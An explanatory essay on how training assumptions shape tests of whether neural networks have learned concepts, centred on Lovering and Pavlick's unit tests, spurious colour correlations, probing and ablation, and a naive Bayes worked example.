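# How training assumptions affect tests of whether a neural network has learned a concept

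## What does it mean to test a neural network for a concept?

A concept test is a procedure whose result researchers take as evidence that a system does or does not have a given concept, such as "cow", "oval", or "plural noun". Researchers can test a neural network by checking how it labels new cases, what they can read from its internal states, and how changing those states affects its answers. The results matter to engineers who want to know how a network will behave on inputs nobody has tried, and to philosophers and cognitive scientists who disagree about whether networks can have concepts at all. They are harder to interpret than they look, because a network's score depends on its training as well as its concepts. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) ran such tests and concluded that passing often depends on "granting assumptions about how concepts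 are acquired".

### How a network learns

A neural network consists of simple units connected by weighted links. Each unit has an activation, a number that depends on the weighted sum of the activations of the units feeding into it, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues explain in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). An image classifier takes in pixel colours as numbers and passes them through several layers of units to produce a score for each possible label. During training, a learning algorithm compares the output with the correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly, repeating this over thousands or millions of examples. People choose the examples and the learning procedure, but they don't write the rule the network uses to label an image "cow", which is determined by the trained weights.

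When a neural network labels a picture, its middle layers produce a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers call an internal representation of the picture. Researchers use the word "representation" for claims of very different strength. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use it and identifies three levels. In the most permissive usage, an internal state represents cows if it statistically depends on whether a cow is there, much as a person's heart rate represents excitement. A stricter usage requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals, or be in a format that later stages of processing could easily use. The strictest requires that the system use the information, so that the state affects what the system does.

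Many networks go through more than one round of training. Pretraining is a first, broad round. A large language model, for example, learns to predict the next word or word fragment in text that contains trillions of them. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round on a particular task. A network that starts the task with random weights learns it "from scratch". The difference matters for testing because a pretrained network has already been trained before it starts the task, and the tester may know little about that earlier training.

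### Cow or green field

Suppose someone trains a classifier to recognise cows in farm photographs, and 99 out of 100 photographs show either both a cow and grass or neither. The usual test is to set aside a random sample of the photographs before training and score the network on them afterwards. A network that responds to cows could score 100 percent, but one that responds only to grass would still score 99 percent. Real classifiers also make mistakes on blurred photographs and odd angles, so nobody would take the missing 1 percent as a sign that the network had learned to detect grass instead of cows.

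The random split causes the problem because it preserves the link between cows and grass in the test photographs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a toy set of stars and moons in which shape, position and the number of white pixels all predict the label. A network using any of these three rules would do well on more pictures of the same kind. To tell the rules apart, the tester needs pictures that differ systematically from the training data, such as stars in new positions or at new sizes. The cow example goes back at least to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which shows a recognition system identifying cows on Alpine pasture but missing them on a beach. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that even large, recent models that handle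 both pictures and text may rely on the background when the object is absent or ambiguous.

In this example, being a cow is the target feature, the property that defines the concept under test. Grass is a spurious feature because it correlates with the concept in the training data but does not define it. Many writers use "shortcut" to mean much the same thing, though *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) notes that "spurious" more often describes an accidental correlation in a badly built dataset, while "shortcut" more often describes a feature that a model easily comes to rely on.

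If the data fit both rules, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer one generalization over others that fit its training data equally well. In an example from Griffiths and colleagues, a learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. One learner guesses "3,4 -> 5", based on the number line. Another guesses "3,4 -> 3", supposing that valid strings share characters with the one it has seen. Both guesses are consistent with the string they were given.

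A network's inductive bias comes partly from its architecture, the measure of error that training reduces, and the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Geirhos and colleagues also include the training data, which makes sense when training comes in rounds, even though bias is supposed to be what the data leave open. Whatever a network learned in pretraining acts as a bias when fine-tuning begins, and Griffiths and colleagues point out that pretrained networks can have entirely different biases from networks trained from scratch. Two networks trained on the same farm photographs could therefore learn different rules.

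### What it takes to have a concept

So far "having the concept" has meant little more than using the right rule. Philosophers ask for more, and they disagree about what. Lovering and Pavlick took their standard from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who in 1998 set out five conditions that any theory of concepts has to meet. In plain words:

1. Concepts are particular things in a mind, and they work there as causes and effects. A walker who thinks "cow" and shuts the gate does so partly because of that thought.
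2. Concepts apply to things in the world. Cows fall under "cow" and horses do not.
3. Concepts are parts of thoughts and of other concepts, and the whole gets its content from its parts. "Brown cow" means what it does because of "brown" and "cow".
4. People learn quite a lot of their concepts.
5. Concepts are public. A farmer and a four-year-old who both have "cow" have literally the same type of concept, however much more the farmer knows about cattle.

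Fodor's fourth condition requires that many concepts be learned, but it doesn't specify how much evidence a learner should need, what kind, or how misleading that evidence may be. Lovering and Pavlick left this condition out of their tests because hardly anyone doubts that networks learn. That is reasonable, but a tester who works from Fodor's conditions still has to find a standard of fair training somewhere else.

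Fodor's list is also one choice among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) introduces concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, then mostly covers disagreements about them. On the classical theory, a concept is a definition, so the concept of a bachelor is that of an unmarried man. Prototype theorists think that a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the typical properties, which explains why people are quicker to call an apple a fruit than to call a plum one. On the "theory theory", a concept gets its content from its place in a body of beliefs, as a scientific term does, so a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Fodor, an atomist, held that the concepts behind single words have no inner structure and get their content from their relation to the world. Some philosophers think concepts have several of these structures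 at once, and a few would give up the notion of a concept altogether.

Which test a researcher should run also depends on what sort of thing a concept is, and this is disputed. If concepts are inner representations that cause behaviour, as Fodor held, then a tester must eventually look inside the network. Others hold that a concept is an ability, for example to tell cats from other things and to draw some inferences about them. On that view, good behaviour provides most of the evidence a tester needs. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, adopts an undemanding account of this kind for networks. He separates a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it, from its meaning, which for a network includes inferential relations such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. He also warns that a set of examples does not pin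 down a concept's meaning, since the same examples can illustrate several concepts. A folder of farm photographs, for instance, illustrates "cow", "grazing animal" and "green field" equally well.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, uses an even looser definition. It defines a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. A network could have many concepts in this sense and still not meet Fodor's conditions. Lovering and Pavlick chose Fodor's conditions because these match ideas in formal linguistics that critics often use to argue against neural networks. They do not claim that his theory should be the standard for artificial systems, and they regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient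 for meeting his conditions.

### Three families of test

Suppose a very small network has two internal units. The cow unit is active when the picture contains a cow, and the grass unit is active when it contains grass. The network outputs "cow" whenever the grass unit is active, and the cow unit has no link to the output.

Behavioural tests use only inputs and outputs. The tester shows the network pictures that break the link between the target feature and the spurious one, such as cows on beaches and meadows without cows. The cleanest test uses a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under test, such as a photograph of a cow in a meadow and the same photograph with the cow edited out. If the label changes, the cow caused the change, at least in that photograph. The two-unit network fails because it answers "cow" both times. In principle, behavioural tests can show which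 properties of the input the labels depend on, across the inputs tried. They do not show how the network arrives at its labels. As Barez and colleagues point out, two networks with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one robust and the other brittle. Behavioural tests are also poor at proving that a network lacks an ability, since the ability may appear only on inputs that nobody tried.

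In probing, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept from the network's internal states. To test for "cow", they run many pictures through the network, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict from those activations alone whether each picture contains a cow. They then score the probe on pictures it was not trained on. On the two-unit network, a probe for "cow" would score perfectly because one of the units carries that information, but the network would still classify empty meadows as cows. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point formally, using a simple network in which a probe recovers information that, by construction, has no causal role. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists the disconnect between the probe and the original network as one of the method's main limitations.

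A network can detect a cow in an image only because the raw pixels contain the information that one is present, so a sufficiently powerful probe could detect the cow from the pixels alone. Baker and colleagues give the biological example of the retina, whose output carries an object's identity in a form that needs much more processing before it is usable. Researchers therefore tend to prefer linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a threshold. A high score from a linear probe suggests that the concept is present in a format that later layers could easily use, but it doesn't show that they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) even recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check by other means.

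Intervention is the main way of checking. Here the tester changes the internal states while the network is working and watches what happens to the output. Ablation means removing from the internal states the part that researchers think encodes a concept. In the simplest linear case, a probe supplies a direction *w* (a list of numbers of length one, in the geometric sense) along which the activations separate cows from everything else. If *h* is the list of activations for a picture, the tester replaces it with

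*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *w*) *w*,

which flattens *h* along *w* and leaves every direction at right angles to *w* untouched. Since *h′* · *w* = 0 for every picture, a linear probe that reads along *w* has nothing left to go on. The tester may have to repeat the step, because a network can encode a concept along several directions. If the network used the concept, its answers should now get worse in the expected way and in no other. In the two-unit network, silencing the cow unit changes no labels, and silencing the grass unit changes all the "cow" labels, which is the right diagnosis.

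Any damage to a network may make it worse, so a sensible control is to remove the same number of directions at random and see whether that hurts performance as much. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes such a control in earlier work on ablation. A tester can also swap states instead of deleting them, by taking the cow information from one picture and patching it into the network's processing of a picture with no cow. The definition of a representation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires a state to carry information that the network uses and to be able to misrepresent, which means that a patch of this kind must predictably make the network more likely to see a cow in the picture without one.

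Interventions come closest to testing Fodor's first condition, that concepts act as causes, but they also depend most on how well the tester's tools work. Lovering and Pavlick observe that when a network fails such a test, the tester cannot tell whether the representation or the ablation was at fault. The ablation may have removed too little, or the wrong thing. Even when a network passes, the test may identify only one of several mechanisms that together produce the behaviour.

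### From a score to a verdict

Suppose a classifier misses most of the cows in the beach test. Whether this shows that it lacks the concept "cow" depends on its training data. If every cow in the training photographs stood on grass, and every patch of grass had a cow on it, nothing in the photographs favored "cow" over "green field", and the failure mostly reflects the network's inductive bias. If a third of the training cows stood in barns and on roads, the same score is much stronger evidence that the network lacks the concept. A pass is no easier to interpret. A network that labels beach cows correctly after training on thousands of them has only done well on familiar kinds of images, and it may be relying on some other spurious feature that nobody has noticed.

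One can put this in terms of probability. The weight of a score *S* as evidence that a network has a concept *C* is the ratio

P(*S* | *C*, *T*, *M*) / P(*S* | not *C*, *T*, *M*),

where *T* stands for the training, meaning both the data and the learning process, and *M* for the measuring instrument, such as the test pictures, the probe or the method of ablation. A ratio well above 1 favours the concept, a ratio well below 1 counts against it, and a ratio near 1 means that the score settles nothing. *T* and *M* appear in both halves. A score therefore supports a verdict about a concept only together with premises about the training data, the learning process and the test instrument. Change the premises and the same number can support a different verdict.

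A training assumption is a premise about what a learner was shown or how it learns. One important assumption concerns spurious correlations: which misleading features occurred with the concept in the training data, how reliably they did so, and whether the data allowed the network to distinguish them from the target feature. Another concerns the amount and variety of examples. A large training set can have very little variety, as with ten thousand photographs of one cow.

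The remaining assumption is about the stage of learning at which the network is tested. A network's rule can change during training, so a test measures the network only as it was when training stopped, and a concept missing then might have appeared later. Some accounts allow a learner to have a concept to a degree, and on those accounts, how much of the concept the network has may also depend on the stage. Lovering and Pavlick suggest measuring learning curves and comparing them with what developmental psychologists predict for people, so that testers can distinguish outright failure from the errors expected of any learner partway through training.

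## What did the unit tests for concepts measure and find?

Software engineers use unit tests, small automatic checks that a function returns what its specification requires. Lovering and Pavlick applied the idea to concepts. They turned four of Fodor's five conditions into checks on what a system does rather than how it does it, so a system may pass whether it stores its concepts as symbols or as long lists of numbers. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks were poor models of thought, but they accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system. They gave no way to tell whether a particular network did, and the unit tests are an attempt to provide one.

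### Eighteen invented words

The test images are computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, divided into 18 classes with invented names. Each class combines one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two edge styles (smooth or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, is a horizontal arrangement of smooth-edged ovals. The tests treat the eight properties, such as "oval" and "horizontal", as atomic concepts, meaning that they have no parts, and "dax" as a composite concept built from three of them. Each class has 1,000 training examples.

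Because Lovering and Pavlick made up the words, they know exactly what each one means, whereas nobody knows exactly what "cow" means. The drawback is that the composite concepts are very simple. An image is a dax if it is horizontal, oval and smooth-edged, and the order of these three properties doesn't matter. Order does matter in most thoughts. Pavlick's slides *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks* give the example that a cat on a mat is not a mat on a cat. A network could pass every unit test and still be unable to represent that difference.

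They also gave the task to 150 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person saw three examples of every class and then assigned new images to one of the 18 names. Across 1,500 answers, the majority label matched the intended one 63 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. The mistakes followed a pattern. For instance, people often confused "gix" with "gip" because the difference between a smooth and a fuzzy edge was hard to see.

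Lovering and Pavlick attributed these errors to eyesight, because someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat. This seems right, but it is a generous allowance, since few people would say that a network scoring 63 percent on these images had learned what the words mean. The networks also had 1,000 examples per class while the people had three, so comparing their scores is little help in judging which of them learns better. The standard for the networks is therefore an imaginary person with perfect vision who already knows the words.

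### Five encoders and four functions

The tests treat a network as a set of functions. The first, `encode`, turns an image into a list of numbers. Lovering and Pavlick used five encoders:

- a residual network (a common design for deep image classifiers) pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs
- a residual network from CLIP, a system that learned from pictures and their captions
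- a vision transformer, which has a different architecture, also from CLIP
- a residual network with random starting weights
- a small convolutional network with four layers, also with random starting weights

They used the three pretrained encoders as they were, with no further training. They trained the other two to classify the task images.

The second function, `predict`, is a linear classifier that takes the encoder's output and returns one of the 18 names. The other two functions are only for diagnosis. `has_concept` is a set of linear probes that identify the layout, shape and edge style from the encoder's output, and `ablate` removes a concept from that output.

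For `ablate`, Lovering and Pavlick used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). The method trains a linear classifier to find the property, removes the directions that classifier uses from the representation, and repeats both steps until no linear classifier can find the property. Lovering and Pavlick report results after the first round only, because that round removes the most prominent direction. Since the method removes only information that a linear classifier can use, they made `predict` and `has_concept` linear too.

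They count all four functions as part of the system under test, so the same encoder could fail with one version of `ablate` and pass with a better one.

### Are the labels grounded in the right features?

To pass `is_grounded`, a network has to give each image the name that the ideal observer would give it:

`predict(encode(x)) == gt_label(x)`

Here `gt_label` returns the correct name. The test is purely behavioural and combines two of Fodor's conditions, that concepts apply to things in the world and that different thinkers can share them.

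The test images are minimal pairs. Lovering and Pavlick generated 1,000 random backgrounds (the positions and sizes of the shapes) and rendered each one in all 18 combinations of layout, shape and edge. A dax and the matching "blick" therefore differ in shape, with ovals in one and rectangles in the other, but the total area of the shapes and the distances between them are the same. The networks were right on about 98 percent of these images.

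That was so high that they made the task harder by tying each class to a colour. In the new training data, an image has its class's colour with probability *p* and one of the other 17 colours otherwise. They tried *p* = 90, 99 and 100 percent, as well as 5.6 percent (one in 18), at which colour is unrelated to class. In the test images, colour is part of the background, so all 18 versions of a background have the same colour. A network that used only colour would assign all 18 to the same class and get one right, an accuracy of 5.6 percent.

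Every network got worse as the link between colour and class grew stronger. With 99 percent of each class in one colour, the pretrained networks still scored 75 percent. Suppose a network uses the right features on a fraction *q* of the images and colour on the rest. Its score is then *q* + (1 − *q*)/18, so a score of 75 percent means *q* is about 0.74. At 100 percent, the pretrained networks classified images by shape instead of colour about half the time, although shape and colour had always matched in the training images.

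Lovering and Pavlick count the 75 percent as a positive result, although they begin by saying that a network with properly grounded concepts should label the images perfectly in all settings, which none of them did. Their reasons are the 98 percent on the ordinary data and the fact that Fodor's conditions do not say what a learner should do with a misleading colour, which could mislead even a system built from explicit symbols. If the coloured data also had 1,000 images per class, about ten daxes were in the wrong colour at *p* = 99 percent. Whether 75 percent is a success or a failure then depends on whether one thinks ten counterexamples in a thousand should be enough for a learner. At *p* = 100 percent, the training data support "dax means red" and the intended meaning equally well, so the score measures only which of the two the network learns.

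### Did pretraining make the difference?

The colour test was one of the few on which the pretrained networks clearly did better than those trained from scratch. Lovering and Pavlick concluded that pretraining had given them an inductive bias "for shape over color". In her slides, Pavlick more cautiously called the advantage preliminary. Her caution is justified because the two groups of networks differed in more than their pretraining.

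| | Encoder left frozen | Encoder trained on the task images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Residual network (ImageNet), residual network (CLIP), vision transformer (CLIP) | Not tested |
| Random starting weights | Not tested | Residual network, small convolutional network |

The encoders with random starting weights learned from the biased images, so every layer could adapt to pick up colour and lose information about shape. The pretrained encoders were frozen, and only the linear classifier on top of them learned from the biased images. Their higher scores may come from pretraining, from not being trained on misleading data afterwards, or from both. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't test pretrained encoders trained further on the biased images, or frozen encoders with random weights.

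Freezing an encoder can by itself change the result a good deal. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting the same pretrained networks: training only a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, or training every layer. On new images from the same source as the training data, the fully trained networks were slightly more accurate, at 85 percent against 83. On images from different sources, the networks with frozen encoders were more accurate, at 66 percent against 59, averaged over ten datasets. Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that full training changes the encoder's features only for the kinds of input in the training data. The new classifier then fits the changed features and works less well on inputs whose features stayed as they were. Their datasets involve changes such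 as photographs to sketches, not a colour tied to a class, so one can't subtract the seven-point difference from the unit-test scores. The difference is still large enough to make freezing the encoder a confound worth worrying about.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) made a closer comparison in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They tinted ImageNet photographs by mixing a colour into every pixel. In the training images, the tint was specific to the class half the time and random otherwise. In the test images, it was always random. They trained all the layers of two pretrained vision transformers on the biased images, which fills one of the empty cells, and compared them with a network of the same architecture trained from scratch. On the test images, the pretrained networks had almost no advantage beyond what their accuracy on the biased images would predict.

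When Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a pretrained CLIP network so lightly that it barely changed, it kept a substantial advantage, though it was less accurate overall. Such light training is close to freezing, so this result suggests that some of the advantage in the unit tests came from freezing the encoders. However, when 90 percent of the photographs had the tint of their class, the pretrained networks showed more of an advantage even after normal training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that other tints were so rare in this case that the test images were almost a new kind of input, and they argue that new kinds of input are where pretraining helps.

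They back this up with a proof for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The starting weights affect the trained classifier only in directions at right angles to all the training examples. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, *s* for shape and *c* for colour, each either 1 or −1, and the two are always equal in training. Every training step then changes the weights on *s* and *c* by the same amount, so the difference between the two weights never changes. For a test image with *s* = 1 and *c* = −1, the classifier's score is that difference. If the classifier started with more weight on shape, it classifies this image by shape, however long it trains. Once the training set also includes images where *s* and *c* differ, the data alone determine where training ends up.

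By this argument, pretraining should help most when colour and class always go together and very little when one often appears without the other. The striking unit-test figures come from bias levels of 99 and 100 percent, so the weak results at milder levels don't refute Lovering and Pavlick. Independent evidence also supports them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes an experiment that used one residual network design on four datasets and varied only the starting weights. Random weights were not competitive with pretrained ones on two image datasets, one of birds whose type correlates with the background and one of satellite pictures. The gap was much smaller on a dataset of faces.

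Even if pretraining does deserve the credit, a bias towards shape may be a less impressive thing than it sounds. A frozen encoder still passes colour information on to the linear classifier, and Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that linear classifiers tend to rely on whatever varies most in the representation. They analyse the max-margin classifier, the one that separates the classes with the smallest possible weights. After rescaling so that the representation varies equally in every direction, its weights *v* minimise

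Σ *v*ₖ² / λₖ,

where λₖ is the original variance in direction *k*. Weight in a high-variance direction is cheap, so the classifier uses that direction if it can.

In the example with two numbers, suppose the encoder outputs *a*·*s* and *b*·*c*, where *s* is shape, *c* is colour, and *a* and *b* set their scales. A classifier trained by gradient descent from zero weights ends up with weights in the ratio *a* to *b*. When shape and colour conflict, its score is proportional to *a*² − *b*², so it classifies by shape if shape has the larger scale. This preference is still an inductive bias, and pretraining may well have produced it, but rescaling the encoder's output could remove it. On the bird dataset, Holstege and colleagues found that rescaling all directions to equal variance raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images by 13.5 percentage points.

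The experiment therefore supports the claim that frozen, pretrained encoders with a linear classifier on top are less easily misled by colour than networks trained entirely on the biased images. Attributing this difference to pretraining would require testing the combinations missing from the table, which would not be difficult.

### Is "oval" the same concept in every image?

A network can label every dax correctly without having anything inside it that corresponds to "oval". The remaining tests look for such parts. The first of them, `is_token_of_type`, comes from an argument by Fodor and Pylyshyn about reasoning. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference works only if "rabbits" is the same concept both times, and merely similar concepts would not do. In the test, a single fixed procedure has to find each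 atomic concept in every image where it belongs:

`has_concept(encode(x), c)` is true for every part `c` of the image's class.

The probes must detect "oval", "horizontal" and "smooth" in a dax. If the network represents "horizontal" the same way in a dax and a blick, which has rectangles, the probes must also detect "horizontal" in the blick.

Lovering and Pavlick trained the probes on some classes and tested them on others. They call a group of classes that differ in just one respect a slice. "Dax", "slup" and "surp" form a slice because all three consist of smooth-edged ovals and differ only in layout. In the harder version of the test, they trained the layout probe on one slice, so every horizontal image in its training data was a dax. In the easier version, they trained it on all the slices but one. For layout, that meant training on 15 classes and testing on the other three.

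The probes were more than 99 percent accurate on classes they had seen. On unseen classes, they scored around 75 percent after training on one slice and higher after training on many. Chance is 33 percent for layout and shape and 50 percent for edge style. Lovering and Pavlick describe the results as positive overall and say that the representations of atomic concepts appear to be the same across contexts. This reading is lenient for the one-slice version, where scores are right around 75 percent, because in their later tests they count a score as high only if it is above 75 percent. It is also not obvious why a probe that detects "horizontal" almost perfectly in a dax would miss it so often in a blick if the representation were the same in both.

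They answer that the probe needs varied examples to learn which features define the concept. A probe trained only on ovals cannot separate what all horizontal images share from what is specific to horizontal ovals. This is plausible, and they acknowledge that it moves the discussion from what a concept is to how a learner acquires one.

But the learner here is the probe. The three pretrained encoders had no training on the task in either version of the test, so they produced the same numbers for the same image, and only the probe's training changed. The improvement therefore shows that the tester needed more examples to find a direction that works across classes, not that these networks needed more examples to form the concept "horizontal". One could equally argue that the test should use as many classes as possible, since the question is whether such a direction exists, and that the results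 with many slices are therefore the relevant ones.

### Can one part be removed without harming the others?

People can combine "oval" with any layout, which suggests that the concept doesn't have a layout built into it. To test for this, `is_modular` removes one part of a composite concept and checks the rest. With `z = ablate(encode(x), y)`, two things have to hold:

- `has_concept(z, y)` is false, so the removed part is gone
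- `has_concept(z, c)` is true for every other part `c`, so the others survive

Removing the layout from a dax should take away "horizontal" and leave "oval" and "smooth". In practice, Lovering and Pavlick removed all three layouts together, or all three shapes, or both edge styles. After each removal, the probe for the removed property should fall to chance or lower, and the probes for the other two properties should stay above 75 percent. Lovering and Pavlick admit that this threshold is arbitrary and say they chose one to have an explicit line between pass and fail.

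The networks mostly passed. The results varied more when the diagnostic functions were trained on one slice, and the probes for the surviving properties sometimes got worse, so removing "vertical" from an image also damaged "oval" somewhat. With the CLIP vision transformer, removing layout left the layout probe slightly above chance in the one-slice version and far below chance in the many-slice version. Lovering and Pavlick count scores below chance as successful removal. That is a little odd, because a probe with no information about layout would be right a third of the time. If a probe is right less often than that, its answers must still depend on the layout.

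The damage in the one-slice version is a problem for Fodor's idea of concepts as reusable parts. If removing "vertical" also changes "oval", it is hard to see how the same "oval" could combine with "ring". Lovering and Pavlick reply that the results would become unambiguously positive if one concedes that "models might require sufficient training in order to learn modular concept representations". But as with the previous test, comparing one slice with many varies the training of the diagnostic functions, so it gives no direct evidence that more training would make an encoder's representations more modular.

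Their summary lists questions that these results leave open, including how concepts should be learned "in the face of spurious correlations" and "how many training examples are necessary". For the colour test, these questions are about the system that does the labelling, while for the two tests with slices they are mostly about the probes and the ablation.

### Do the parts cause the label?

So far the tests have shown that a probe can find "oval" in a dax and that `ablate` can take it out. Neither shows that the network uses "oval" when it says "dax", just as a cow unit with no link to the output does nothing for a cow detector. `is_causal` tests Fodor's condition that concepts act as causes. After the removal of a concept `c`, the labels given by

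`predict(ablate(encode(x), c))`

should be at chance with respect to `c` and otherwise the same as before.

Suppose the tester removes layout from the representation of a dax. The representation should still encode smooth-edged ovals, so the network shouldn't answer "blick", which requires rectangles. But it should no longer encode whether the ovals form a row, a column or a ring, so the network should answer "dax", "slup" and "surp" about equally often. Lovering and Pavlick therefore scored each answer on whether the name matched the right layout, which should happen a third of the time, and whether it matched the right shape and edge style, which should happen more than 75 percent of the time.

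All five networks failed this test. With layout removed, they still gave names with the right layout far more often than chance, and the same happened for the other properties. The result was the same whether the images came from seen or unseen classes, and whether `ablate` had learned from one slice or many, although more varied training data had helped with the two previous tests.

Lovering and Pavlick infer that `predict` and `has_concept` use different parts of the representation. The network may have a separate symbol for "oval and horizontal" in addition to its symbols for "oval" and "horizontal", and `predict` may use only the composite one. Whether Fodor could accept this depends on whether the composite symbol itself depends on its parts.

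Alternatively, `ablate` may not have removed enough. Ravfogel and colleagues say that a single projection is not sufficient. They ran 35 rounds to remove gender from a set of word representations and found that dozens to hundreds of directions carried it. By the end, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100 percent to 49.3 percent, but a small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85 percent accuracy.

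Incomplete removal could produce the pattern in the unit tests. Suppose two of the encoder's output numbers each reveal the layout, and the layout probe relies on the first while `predict` relies on the second. The first round of `ablate` also finds the first number and deletes it. The network then passes `is_modular` because the probe fails, but it fails `is_causal` because `predict` still has the second number and its output doesn't change. This would happen even if the network used layout in the way Fodor requires.

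Lovering and Pavlick tried more rounds of projection. Performance then fell for all the concepts, including those they were not trying to remove, which they count as another kind of failure. The network's representations of the concepts may be entangled, or repeated projection may remove more than its target. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) gives some support to the second explanation, reporting that a single, better-aimed projection achieved comparable removal and disturbed the rest of the representation less. Either way, the failure shows why a separate causal test is needed. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) later supported this point, reporting that assuming information is used because it can be read out gave the wrong verdict in 13 of 34 cases.

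They also looked for the missing causal link in the encoder's earlier layers. The network might detect "oval" and "horizontal" early on, combine them into "dax" by the last layer, and no longer use the parts when it assigns a name. If so, the parts should become detectable before the whole, and a network should mislabel a dax as a blick exactly when it has misidentified the ovals as rectangles.

To check this, they trained probes for layout, shape and edge style at each layer, along with a classifier for the 18 names. They then worked out which name the three probes implied and compared it with the classifier's output. For example, if the three probes were right 90, 80 and 95 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the implied name would be right about 68 percent of the time. On average, the results matched the prediction fairly well. The names became readable only after the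 three features did, and for most networks the classifier was about as accurate as the combined probes, though often slightly better.

Image by image, the agreement was much weaker. Lovering and Pavlick measured it with normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the classifier's answer is independent of the name the probes imply and 1 if each determines the other. It was low until the last layer for most networks, except possibly the CLIP vision transformer. So the probes and the classifier made about the same number of mistakes, but on different images. This doesn't rule out a causal link either, because if a layer doesn't yet distinguish ovals from rectangles, the probe and the classifier may both be guessing, and two guesses will often differ even when they rest on the same information. Pavlick's slides show a tick for each of the first three requirements and a warning sign, rather than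 a cross, for the causal one.

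## Does relying on a spurious feature show that the concept is missing?

Suppose daxes are nearly always red in the training images and blicks nearly always blue, and a trained network labels a blue dax "blick". The network may never have learned what "dax" means, or it may have the concept and still give the wrong answer because the colour is strong evidence for another class. Lovering and Pavlick's remark that colour could mislead even a symbolic system, such as naive Bayes, suggests the second explanation. Pavlick adds in her slides that a symbolic system may work with probabilities, so its prior expectations can outweigh the evidence in a particular image.

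They don't work the example out. It is worth doing, because the numbers show how far this excuse goes and what it depends on.

### A learner that has the concept and follows the colour

A naive Bayes classifier scores each class by multiplying how common the class is by how probable each observed feature is within it:

P(class | shape, colour) ∝ P(class) × P(shape | class) × P(colour | class)

It is "naive" because it treats the features as independent within a class. Here "shape" means the whole combination of layout, shape and edge style that defines a class. The learner has an explicit symbol for each of the 18 combinations and the right name for each symbol, so it has the concepts by construction. Its only weakness is that its shape detector is right on 98 percent of images, which is about the networks' accuracy on the ordinary data. The detector's errors are spread evenly over the other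 17 classes. All the classes are equally common, so P(class) makes no difference.

If this learner is given a blue dax and the detector reports a dax, the shape favours "dax" over "blick" by 0.98/(0.02/17), or about 833 to 1. The colour favours "blick" over "dax" by *p*/((1 − *p*)/17), where *p* is the share of training images whose colour matched their class.

| Colour matches class in training | Odds for the wrong class from a misleading colour | Odds for the right class from shape | Learner follows | Score on the test images |
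|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 153 to 1 | 833 to 1 | Shape | 98% |
| 99% | 1,683 to 1 | 833 to 1 | Colour | 5.6% |
| 100% | Unlimited | 833 to 1 | Colour | 5.6% |

Both sets of odds have the same form, so the learner follows the detector or the colour, whichever is more reliable. It switches from shape to colour when *p* passes 98 percent. At 100 percent, no dax in the training data was blue, so P(blue | dax) is zero and the learner never classifies a blue object as a dax, whatever its shape.

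The learner has the concept throughout, yet at *p* = 99 percent it scores no better than a network that uses only colour, and far below the pretrained networks' 75 percent. On images like those in the training data, using colour is the better policy, because colour gives the right class 99 percent of the time and the detector only 98 percent. Nothing in the training data indicates that the test images will break this pattern. A low score on the colour test is therefore not enough by itself to show that a learner lacks the concept.

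This result depends heavily on the assumed noise. If the detector is right 99.9 percent of the time, the shape favours "dax" by about 17,000 to 1, and the learner classifies by shape even at *p* = 99 percent. The noise may also vary between images. If the detector is 99.9 percent reliable on 74 percent of the images and 92.6 percent reliable on the rest, its average reliability is still 98 percent, but a learner that takes the difference into account would score 98 percent at *p* = 90 percent and about 75 percent at *p* = 99 percent, as the pretrained networks do. This match is weak evidence that the networks work this way, because some mixture of clear and unclear images would fit almost any score.

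However, this learner relies on colour only when the shapes are hard to make out, which suggests a further check. Pavlick similarly distinguishes an ideal symbolic learner from one with noisy observations, and expects the noisy learner's errors on the task to follow from its errors of observation. If a network labels images by colour even when it can identify their shapes almost perfectly, noisy perception is a poor explanation for its reliance on colour.

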